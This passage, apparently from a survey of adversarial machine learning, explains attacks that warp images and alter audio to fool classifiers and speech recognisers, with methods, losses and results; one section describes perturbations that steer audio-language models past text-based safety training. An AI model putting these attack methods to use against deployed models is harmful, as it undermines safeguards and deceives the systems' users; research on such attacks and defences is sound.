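This is DeepFool's projection formula with displacements in place of changes to pixel values. The attacker smooths the displacements, warps the picture, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. The displacements are largest along edges, because moving pixels within an evenly coloured area, such as a clear sky, has no effect. Xiao and colleagues also found that stAdv's warps were concentrated along edges.

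ADef limits the largest distance that any pixel moves, whereas stAdv penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move. With a limit of 3 pixels, ADef succeeded on 98.9% of the ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and on 99.8% of those that a ResNet-101 had. On average, the largest displacement in a picture was about 0.6 pixels, but the largest change to a pixel value was about 50 of the 255 brightness steps, far above the usual limits for noise attacks. Success depended partly on letting neighbouring pixels move differently. When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed the displacements over a distance eight times as large, success on Inception v3 fell to 67.5%.

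*STBA* (2024) describes a black-box warping attack that estimates gradients from queries and warps only the fine detail of the image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) uses a single displacement field to warp many images.

### The smallest transformation of the whole picture

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, also looked for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but allowed only transformations of the whole picture, such as rotation, shifting, scaling and changes of perspective. Their method, ManiFool, computes the input gradient and keeps only the part that a small allowed transformation can produce. It then applies that transformation and repeats these steps until the label changes.

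To find the smallest transformation, ManiFool needs a common scale for degrees of rotation and pixels of shift. Kanbak and colleagues split a transformation into many tiny steps, add up the L2 lengths of the changes between successive images, and divide the total by the L2 length of the original image. They add up the steps because the direct distance between the first and last images can be misleading. If the striped picture shifts by two pixels, the stripes line up again and the direct distance is zero, ignoring the edges, but the summed distance is twice that of a one-pixel shift.

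On MNIST, Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, an older method that searches a grid of transformations and always finds the smallest one on that grid that fools the classifier. ManiFool's transformations were only 1% to 9% larger on average, and for rotations combined with shifts it took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 23.9 for Manitest. Gradients therefore worked much better here than in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. However, Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer false peaks on MNIST than on photographs, and they doubt that ManiFool gets this close to the true minimum in general.

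Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool to compare ImageNet classifiers. Within each family of networks, deeper versions took larger transformations to fool. But the 18-layer ResNet was easier to fool than the 16-layer VGG, so depth was not the only factor.

### Colour changes and Wasserstein distance

Some attackers also ignore the usual norms by changing colours instead of positions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) combines the two ideas by applying a displacement field to an image's colour information, which moves the colours slightly but leaves the light and dark structure in place.

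Other attacks limit a perturbation by its Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn the original image into the perturbed one by moving brightness between pixels. Work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. If an image's total brightness is 1, moving a tenth of it by one pixel takes 0.1 units of work, and shifting the whole image by one pixel takes at most 1. According to *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), this distance grows roughly in proportion to the strength of common image changes, whereas L2 distance does not.

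The attack is projected gradient descent with a different projection, which brings the image back within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original. This projection is hard to compute, so *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses an approximation. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximation left images much closer to the original than the limit allowed. This made the early attack weaker than it could have been, so tests that relied on it overstated models' robustness.

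### Noise training and data augmentation

Adversarial training against bounded noise gives little protection against rotations and shifts, and can make a network more vulnerable to them. The table gives accuracy under Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, in per cent:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Against bounded noise | 1.2 | 6.0 | – |
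| With random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| On the worst of ten rotations and shifts | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |

The results for warps are less consistent. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the warping attack stAdv fooled networks trained against PGD noise on 28% to 50% of images. Noise attacks mostly fooled the same networks on under 10% of MNIST digits and 14% to 23% of CIFAR-10 images. Noise training still gave some protection against warps, since stAdv fooled undefended networks on nearly every image. Xiao and colleagues appear to have built the warps on undefended networks, so warps built against the trained networks themselves might succeed more often.

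More surprisingly, Alaifari and colleagues found that their warps fooled MNIST networks trained against PGD noise less often than networks trained against the warps themselves. The warps succeeded on 6.7% and about 20% of digits for two noise-trained networks, but on 54% and 45% for the same designs trained against warps. Alaifari and colleagues caution that the result needs testing on ImageNet. The noise-trained networks may not have been more robust to warps, since ADef relies on gradients and may have missed many warps that would have worked. Engstrom and colleagues' noise-trained MNIST network, for example, kept 81.2% accuracy under gradient search but only 1.2% under grid search.

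*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that noise robustness and spatial robustness conflict in a simple two-class problem. Each input is a grid of numbers, with one strong clue to the class at a known position and many weak clues elsewhere. Bounded noise can overwhelm the weak clues because many small changes add up. A noise-robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong clue. But an attacker who can shift the image by up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong clue to any of 49 positions and hide it among the other numbers there. A classifier that resists shifts has to ignore those positions and rely on the weak clues. Real images may not have this structure, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible but not how strong it is in practice.

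An attacker can also combine noise with rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two kinds of change roughly added up. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that defences designed for L-infinity noise fail against such combinations, and proves that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier can resist them to any useful degree.

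Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images. As the table shows, adding random rotations and shifts helped greatly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. The standard ImageNet training already included random cropping, and a network trained without cropping scored only 16.5% under grid search.

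Training on the worst of ten random transformations worked better, and kept accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs at 76.1%. At each step, the trainer tries ten versions of an image and uses the one with the highest loss, so training takes about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues then added voting, in which the network classifies several slightly turned and shifted copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Together, the two methods raised accuracy under grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Training on ManiFool's transformations also made a ResNet-18 harder to fool. After one extra pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, altered with ManiFool, the smallest transformation that fooled the network rose from an average of 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 when the images were altered with random transformations of similar size.

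### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the networks in these experiments were convolutional. Such networks apply the same weights at every position, but shifts still affect them because they also shrink the image inside the network, for instance by keeping every second value. A one-pixel shift changes which values they keep, an effect called aliasing. Vision transformers have a further weakness because they divide the image into a fixed grid of patches.

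In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, under every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels that left one side of the image re-entering on the other. In the worst case, ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the small version of XCiT and from 70.4% to 50.9% for an even smaller one. They then redesigned the network to filter out fine detail before each shrinking step and to use a form of attention that treats a shifted image the same way as the original. The redesigned small version fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69. In a more realistic test, where content moved out of view, an ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models compared.

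This kind of redesign addresses shifts, but large pretrained models also have trouble with rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) used features from DINOv2, Meta's image model trained without labels, to mark out objects in photographs. Rotating the images by 90° reduced the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0.76 to 0.46, while shifting them with wrap-around hardly changed it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much nine ordinary edits, including changes in brightness and contrast and elastic distortion, changed the embeddings that CLIP and DINOv2 produce. Every edit changed the embeddings of CLIP's transformer versions less than those of its ResNet versions of similar size.

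In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether turning one picture could produce another. With photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, the figures fell to 70% and 55%. Newer models have since replaced both. The task also differs from classification, since a model can recognise a tilted dog as a dog without being able to match it to the upright picture.

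None of these tests on pretrained models searched for the most harmful transformation, so an attacker who did could probably cause more errors. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, using warps that imitate wrinkles in cloth or paper. The attack adds up ripples of three sizes, spreading from random centres, to model an uneven surface, then shifts each pixel according to the surface's slope at that point. It uses an evolutionary search, as the one-pixel attack does, to find wrinkles that fool the model, testing up to 350 candidates per image. On 300 photographs in 30 categories, the attack lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models from 93–98% to 42–66%. The same altered photographs also affected models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers, for example, dropped from 68% to 45%.

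Some of this damage comes from simulated shading rather than warping. Hu and colleagues also multiply each pixel's brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.2, so parts of a picture can become much darker. The changes are noticeable. When they used GPT-4o to rate how natural the pictures looked, it gave the originals an average of 3.65 and the most effective wrinkled versions between 2.29 and 2.72.

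## Altering sound files

An attacker adds small numbers to a sound file's samples until the network's output changes, much as with an image's pixels. Attacks on sound differ from attacks on images in how the network processes the input, what it outputs, and what people can perceive.

### From samples to a spectrogram

In a common format for speech, each of the 16,000 samples a second is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Most speech recognisers first convert these samples into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and frequency along the other. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, describe the usual steps:

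1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames and multiply each by a fixed curve, usually one that fades its edges.
2. Apply the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a frame down into pure tones and gives the strength and phase (timing) of each.
3. Keep the squared strength of each tone and discard the phase.
4. Take the logarithm.

Many systems also group neighbouring frequencies into bands that roughly match how people hear pitch. Some newer networks, such as wav2vec 2.0, skip these steps and take the raw samples as input.

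Each of these steps has a derivative. The Fourier transform, for instance, is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Back-propagation can therefore continue through the spectrogram to the samples, so the attacker can optimise the waveform directly. Some earlier attackers had to work out suitable sound features first and then look for a sound that produced them.

### One label for a whole recording

A sound-event classifier labels a clip as, for example, a siren or a barking dog. Like an image classifier, it outputs one logit per class, so FGSM, PGD and the logit margin apply with audio samples in place of pixel values.

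In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained five copies of a small network to identify the spoken digit, from one to nine, in one-second recordings. They then altered recordings to make one copy output a chosen wrong digit. The other four gave the same wrong digit 99% of the time. The copies shared their design, training data and random seed, so this was an easy test of whether an attack on one network works on another.

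A speaker recognition system compares a voice with recordings of enrolled speakers and gives each speaker a score. For verification, it accepts a claimed identity if that speaker's score passes a threshold. For identification, it picks the speaker with the highest score, and some systems can also return no match. A targeted attack raises the score of the speaker the attacker wants to impersonate.

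*Who is Real Bob?* (2019) used two speaker recognition systems to build adversarial voices, then tested the voices on other systems, including eight built for the purpose. Some of the eight differed from the original two only in their settings or training data, while one used an entirely different method. Systems that differed more from the one used to build a voice were harder to fool.

### Transcription and the sequence loss

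A transcription system has to output a whole sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, so it can't have one logit for each. DeepSpeech, a leading speech recogniser in 2018, instead outputs a set of probabilities 50 times a second, one each for the letters a to z, the space, and a blank that stands for no character. To turn a sequence of these characters into text, it merges consecutive repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "c c – a t t" becomes "cat". A blank between two identical letters stops them from being merged, so "b – b" becomes "bb".

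Many sequences therefore produce the same text, depending on when each letter starts and how long it lasts. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up the probabilities of all of them:

Pr(t) = Σ over sequences π that reduce to t of ( π₁'s probability in frame 1 × π₂'s probability in frame 2 × … )

The CTC loss is −log Pr(t). Suppose there are two frames and the target text is "a". The network assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, and assigns the remaining probability to the blank. Three sequences reduce to "a": "a a" with probability 0.18, "a –" with 0.42 and "– a" with 0.12. The total is 0.72, so the loss is −log 0.72 ≈ 0.33. For real recordings, a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing every sequence.

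### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this loss to make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. They measured the size of the perturbation δ by comparing its loudest sample with the loudest sample of the original recording x, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀( max|δ| / max|x| )

If the speech peaks at 16,000 and the perturbation at 500, the ratio is 1/32, so the perturbation is about −30 dB relative to the speech. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the perturbation ten times smaller. This measure is a relative form of the L-infinity norm.

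For a target phrase t, the attack works as follows:

1. Set a generous limit τ on dBₓ(δ).
2. Compute the CTC loss for t and follow its gradient back through the network and the preprocessing to every sample of the recording.
3. Adjust all the samples together by gradient descent to minimise ‖δ‖² + c·CTC-loss(x + δ, t), keeping the perturbation below the limit τ.
4. When DeepSpeech outputs exactly t, lower τ and continue. Stop when no solution turns up at the new limit, or after 5,000 steps.

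Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten incorrect target phrases for each. The attack produced the exact target phrase for every pair. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below that of the speech, or about 1/35 as high, though the difference ranged from about 15 to 45 dB. Each extra letter in the target phrase raised the perturbation by about 0.1 dB. One example took about an hour to generate on a graphics card of the time.

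They also tried harder and easier tasks:

| Task | Average level of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Replace speech with another phrase | −31 dB |
| The same, with a margin loss | −38 dB |
| Produce 50 characters a second, the maximum | −18 dB |
| Make classical music transcribe as a phrase | −20 dB |
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB |

Carlini and Wagner adapted the margin loss from their image attack. Minimising the CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network outputs "ABCX", for example, it also strengthens the "A", although only the last letter needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the timing of the letters from a first successful attack, kept it fixed, and penalised only the frames in which another character still scored higher than the target one. They also gave each character its own constant c, since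 some are harder to produce than others. The resulting perturbations were quieter, but they were sure to work only if the recogniser chose the most likely character in every frame. With beam search, which compares many sequences, the text often came close to the target phrase without matching it.

Silence is the easiest target because the attacker only has to suppress sounds. Carlini and Wagner suggest that this also explains why long recordings are easier to redirect to a chosen phrase than short ones. A long sentence contains many sounds, and the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit that phrase.

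A single FGSM step could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe, but it could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss at first fell faster in the FGSM direction than towards a known adversarial example, but it levelled off well above what the attack needed to succeed. Carlini and Wagner took this as evidence that the linear argument fails for audio, and attributed the failure to the preprocessing and the recurrent network, which feeds its state back at every frame. However, the targeted task is also much harder than the untargeted tasks for which FGSM became known. Forcing a whole sentence requires a larger change to the original, and a linear approximation would be less accurate over that distance for images too.

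Adding random noise to the finished examples removed the target phrase from their transcriptions, even when the noise was too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech. Optimising the perturbation for its average effect under many samples of such noise (expectation over transformation) fixed this, but made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Surviving MP3 compression required a perturbation about 15 dB louder. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

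### Hiding the perturbation under the sound

A perturbation 31 dB below the peak of the speech is quiet, but it continues through the pauses between words, where little else covers it. A perturbation placed where other sounds hide it can contain more energy and still be harder to hear. Lea Schönherr explains in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) that while the ear is processing a sound at one frequency, it misses other quiet sounds for a few milliseconds. The MP3 format makes files smaller by dropping detail that listeners would not hear because of this effect, and an attacker can use the same effect to decide where to add noise.

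Schönherr and colleagues applied the hearing model of the MP3 format to Kaldi, a widely used recogniser. Kaldi's network estimates how likely each unit of speech sound is in each frame, and a separate search then finds the likeliest words. The attack has three parts:

1. Find the timing of the target sentence's sounds that best suits the existing recording. If this fails, spread the sounds evenly.
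2. Compute the masking threshold H for every time and frequency in the original.
3. Run gradient descent on the waveform, but multiply the gradient at each time and frequency by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks as the perturbation approaches the threshold and reaches zero at λ decibels above it. A second factor further reduces changes where the threshold is low.

Timing the sounds well made the attack much more successful. Schönherr and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference text. They used the attacker's target text as the reference, so a lower rate meant a better attack. With λ = 20, the rate was 64% when they spread the sounds evenly and 36% when they fitted the timing to the recording.

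The reported success rate was as high as 98%, based on 100 speech recordings with up to 5,000 steps and λ = 40, a margin of 40 dB that allows a perturbation 100 times as strong as the threshold does. With music and λ = 0, 91 of 100 attempts succeeded. Even at λ = 0, the perturbation could exceed the threshold, because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. On speech at this setting, it exceeded the threshold by an average of 3.1 dB after 500 steps, compared with 10.1 dB when the attack ignored the threshold. The calculation took under two minutes for a ten-second file on an ordinary processor.

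Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss instead. They compute it as follows:

1. Take windows of 2,048 samples (0.128 seconds), each starting 512 samples after the last. For each window, compute the strength of 1,025 frequencies in decibels, scaled so that the strongest is at 96.
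2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in a quiet room and that are the strongest sound within a narrow band around them.
3. Draw a threshold around each masker that slopes down towards lower and higher frequencies.
4. Combine these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence to get one masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

The penalty is the average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0) over all frequencies k, where p(k) is the strength of the perturbation and θ(k) is the threshold, both in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 46 dB there adds 6 to the sum being averaged, and one of 35 dB adds nothing.

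Minimising this penalty from the start worked badly, because it is very hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the network, so Qin and colleagues began with an ordinary attack that kept every sample's change small. They then dropped that limit and minimised the network's loss plus α times the penalty. They raised α every 20 steps if the attack was working and lowered it every 50 steps if it was not.

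The attack targeted Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser that produces its transcript piece by piece. On 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, it made Lingvo transcribe the full target sentence every time. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original clips without a mistake. Listeners noticed these perturbations far less often than Carlini and Wagner's, but the altered clips failed completely in simulated rooms.

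### Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, after training it on some 680,000 hours of speech. It copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings, but Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that it does not resist adversarial noise.

They measured perturbations by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise over the whole clip. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 40 dB the speech has 10,000 times as much energy. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual models against the correct text, and the success rate of a targeted attack, all in per cent:

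| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Untargeted attack, 40 dB | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 82.3 |
| Base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 76.5 |
| Small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 64.7 |
| Large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 82.4 |

Adversarial noise harmed every model at least as much as white noise with 10,000 times the energy. Larger models made fewer errors under both. Olivier and Raj also attacked a smaller recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, and it did about as well as the Whisper model closest in size. Whisper's huge training set helped against random noise but not against untargeted attacks.

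The targeted attack had to make Whisper output one fixed command. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, and the first piece was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. The success rates are rough because they come from only 17 clips. The results for the large model are also inconsistent, since its successful examples have an average ratio of 26.6 dB, although Olivier and Raj say they counted only those above 30 dB.

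Multilingual versions of Whisper first identify the language being spoken, which is an ordinary classification task. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB were enough to make Whisper identify the wrong language. Word error rates then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of the training data, as Whisper produced a mostly meaningless mixture of two languages.

### One perturbation for any recording

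All the attacks on transcription described so far take seconds to hours of computation for each recording, so they can't disrupt speech as someone says it. A universal perturbation can, because the attacker prepares it in advance. Olivier and Raj optimised a single 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences to make Whisper identify speech as Serbian. At about 40 dB, it raised the word error rate on new sentences by 20 to 40 percentage points in all the languages they tested.

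In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made an even simpler attack by adding a short sound before the speech and leaving the speech unchanged. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special end-of-text marker. Raina and colleagues looked for a sound that would make Whisper output this marker first, leaving the transcript empty. They used gradient steps to maximise the marker's probability over many training clips at once. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and no sample may exceed 2% of the maximum amplitude. It probably sounds like a brief burst of static.

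The attack used a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and made them return empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen LibriSpeech clips. Random noise in the same place had no effect. The sounds also produced empty transcripts for at least 92% of clips from lectures, television and other sources. Most of the failures were on long recordings, whose transcripts still lost at least two fifths of their words. The attack was less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. It still blocked all output from the tiny model on at least 94% of clips, but from the medium model on only 11% of French clips and 51% of German ones.

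Another way to attack live speech is to train a second network that takes the start of a sentence and generates noise for what comes next. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) gave such a network a transcript of the first few seconds, extended with a language model's prediction of the next words. The noise covered the next three seconds at 20 dB. When it started without delay, the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser rose from 2% to an average of 28%, compared with 16% when the generator had only the sound and 14% for a universal perturbation.

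The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. Generating the noise takes about 0.6 seconds, and with a delay of half a second, the averages with and without text were 19% and 17%. The guesses may not matter much either. When Xie and colleagues replaced them with a transcript of the words that followed, the attack without delay became weaker. The attack also beat a PGD attack that had the whole recording and the recogniser's gradients, which suggests the PGD attack was far from full strength.

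### Models that listen and answer

Large audio-language models take sound as well as text, and can answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions. An audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with any text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers can use the encoder to get around safety training based on text, and that even natural background noise can steer some models.

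Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed that an attacker needs no access to the language model. They optimised one perturbation to push the encoder's output towards a state that makes the language model give the attacker's chosen answer. The same perturbation worked across recordings and speakers. They report consistently high success with little audible distortion on the openly available Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. The approach resembles M-Attack-V2's use of image encoders, but M-Attack-V2 used surrogates to fool commercial models, whereas Ziv and colleagues demonstrated their attack only on this one model.

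### Why targeted examples rarely transferred

An attacker without access to an image model can often rely on transfer from another model, but for speech recognisers this long seemed hopeless. The survey *SoK* (2020) made the test as easy as possible by using the recogniser's own second and third guesses as targets. For example, "Mary had a little lamb" only had to become "Mary belittled a lamb". Yet according to *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), earlier experiments had found no targeted transfer even between copies of the recogniser DeepSpeech2 that differed only in their random seed.

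Abdullah and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech itself, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They therefore built a tiny recogniser for spoken digits that wrote out its answer letter by letter, and trained five copies of each version. The single-label classifier described earlier was one of these versions:

| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer |
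|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Without the standard frequency features | 60% |
| With a convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| With a single label as output | 99% |
| With a larger vocabulary | 19% |
| With longer sequences of words | 4% |

The last two rows suggest that whole sentences transfer so poorly because every letter must also come out right on the second model. If each of 20 letters had an independent 90% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer only 12% of the time. Recurrent networks make the attack even harder, perhaps because an error in one frame affects later ones.

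*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disagreed with the emphasis on differences between models and argued that the failed examples were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech. It cited CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. CommanderSong's developers had made their examples robust to random noise, and some then transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek.

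Many newer recognisers first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, which is called self-supervised pretraining, and only then learn to transcribe. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) built 85 targeted examples on two such models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, at 30 dB. They used 10,000 steps, randomly switched off parts of these surrogate models during the attack, and kept the version that worked best on a third model.

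Six other models pretrained on the same or similar recordings transcribed 50% to 81% of the target words correctly. Two models pretrained on different data got about 20% right, and four without such pretraining got only 6% to 8%. These rates count individual words, which is a more lenient measure than Carlini and Wagner's requirement of a perfect sentence. Olivier and colleagues also compared wav2vec 2.0 models with and without pretraining, and found that examples transferred well only when both the surrogate and the target were pretrained. They suggest that pretraining leads different models to learn similar features, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer between image classifiers.

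Using varied surrogate models can also help. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that optimises a perturbation on several different recognisers and never queries the target. The attack was used against open models, online services and commercial voice assistants. The paper lists 100% success for it, compared with about 30% and 50% for two earlier attacks that also made no queries.

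Audio examples can therefore transfer between models, contrary to earlier claims, but they still transfer poorly between some kinds of model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, which used untargeted attacks and so were easier, noise built on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19% but had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Whisper learned from transcribed speech and uses the surrounding words to correct for damaged sounds, either of which might explain the difference. A muting sound built for one Whisper model is also unlikely to silence another, although Raina and colleagues trained one sound on several Whisper models at once and it silenced all of them.

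## Attacks played through the air

In an over-the-air attack, the attacker plays the sound aloud to reach a device such as a smart speaker or a phone across a room. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound on the way, whereas a sound file reaches the recogniser with every sample exactly as the attacker set it. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played aloud, and Qin and colleagues' better-hidden ones failed even in simulated rooms.

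### What playback does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones handle a limited range of frequencies, and many microphones filter out everything people cannot hear, so any part of the perturbation outside that range disappears. Within the range, each device strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.

Echoes cause more complicated damage. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about 2 centimetres between one sample and the next. A reflection whose path is a metre longer than the direct one therefore arrives about 47 samples late and mixes with later parts of the sound. The room impulse response describes all these echoes. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single, very short click: the click itself, then weaker copies from the walls, floor and furniture. Every sample of a recording acts like a click of its own size, so the microphone picks up

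y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + …

where x is the sound played and h is the impulse response. This operation is a convolution, written h ∗ x. Suppose a room adds one echo, at half strength, two samples later. A perturbation with the values 4, 0 and −2 then arrives as 4, 0, 0, 0 and −1, because the echo of the first value has cancelled the third.

Room acoustics degrade ordinary speech much less than they degrade a finely tuned perturbation. In the simulated rooms where Qin and colleagues' masked attack failed, Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered speech rose only from 4.5% to 15.4%.

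The attacker also has to deal with background noise. Even faint noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's basic examples from working. Timing is another problem, because the attacker cannot know where in the sound each of the recogniser's short frames will begin.

### Optimising over many rooms

The remedy is to simulate playback during the attack. A convolution is a weighted sum, so back-propagation can continue through it to the perturbation. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over many rooms, an application of expectation over transformation. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, minimised the average of

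Loss( h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w, t ) + c·‖δ‖

over random choices of h and w. Here B is a filter that keeps only the part of the perturbation δ between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, h is the impulse response of a randomly chosen room, w is random noise, and t is the target phrase.

Yakura and Sakuma used 615 recorded impulse responses from public databases. Other researchers generate them with the image source method, which treats each wall as a mirror with a virtual copy of the loudspeaker behind it. The distance to each copy determines how late its echo arrives. *Imperio* (2019) switches to a new impulse response at regular intervals during the optimisation and uses a separate one to check whether the attack works yet. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which covers speaker verification, trains a neural network to predict how a recording will sound after playback.

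Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested how much each part of the simulation contributes. The full version used more than 700 generated rooms, a filter for the loudspeaker and microphone, and random shifts in timing. Protopopov played each finished file ten times through a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop, and counted how often wav2vec 2.0 produced exactly the target text:

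| Simulation | Without masking penalty | With masking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No loudspeaker and microphone filter | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| No time shifts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No rooms | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Leaving out the rooms did the most harm. Without them, 87% of the words were wrong even with the masking penalty, compared with 9% for the complete version. However, each row comes from ten plays of a single file per column, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

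The masking penalty was meant to make the perturbation less audible, but it also made the attack more reliable, which surprised Protopopov. The cause may be extra optimisation. The complete version took 11.5 hours to generate with the penalty and one hour without it, apparently because the search without it stopped as soon as the attack worked in every simulated room. Even with the penalty, the perturbation was audible as noise.

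### Making a recogniser output a chosen phrase

Yakura and Sakuma altered two four-second music clips, one of a Bach cello suite and one of a pop song, so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". They played the altered clips through a loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room, and also broadcast them to a portable FM radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that worked in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten through the radio.

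That 100% probably overstates how reliable the clips are. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, then picked the quietest perturbation that succeeded every time. A version with a true success rate of 80% has about a 1% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so a few of the hundreds of candidates could pass by luck.

The perturbations were also strong. The music had between 1.05 and 22 times as much energy as the perturbation, or 0.2 to 13.4 decibels more. Accepting a success rate of at least 50% allowed quieter perturbations in every case. Simulated rooms helped keep the perturbations quiet. Without them, using only the filter and random noise, Yakura and Sakuma could still produce "hello world", but the perturbation had more energy than the music.

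Qin and colleagues tried whole sentences instead of short phrases. They generated 1,000 random rooms for the optimisation and 100 more for testing, varying the dimensions, the reverberation, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room, then allowed a slightly larger perturbation and required it to work in several rooms at once.

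In the simulated test rooms, Lingvo transcribed the exact target sentence for 63% of 100 clips, or 65% with a higher limit on the perturbation. When Qin and colleagues also pushed the perturbation towards the masking threshold, success fell to 50%. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered clips perfectly in the same rooms. Qin and colleagues say their examples do not yet fully work in real playback.

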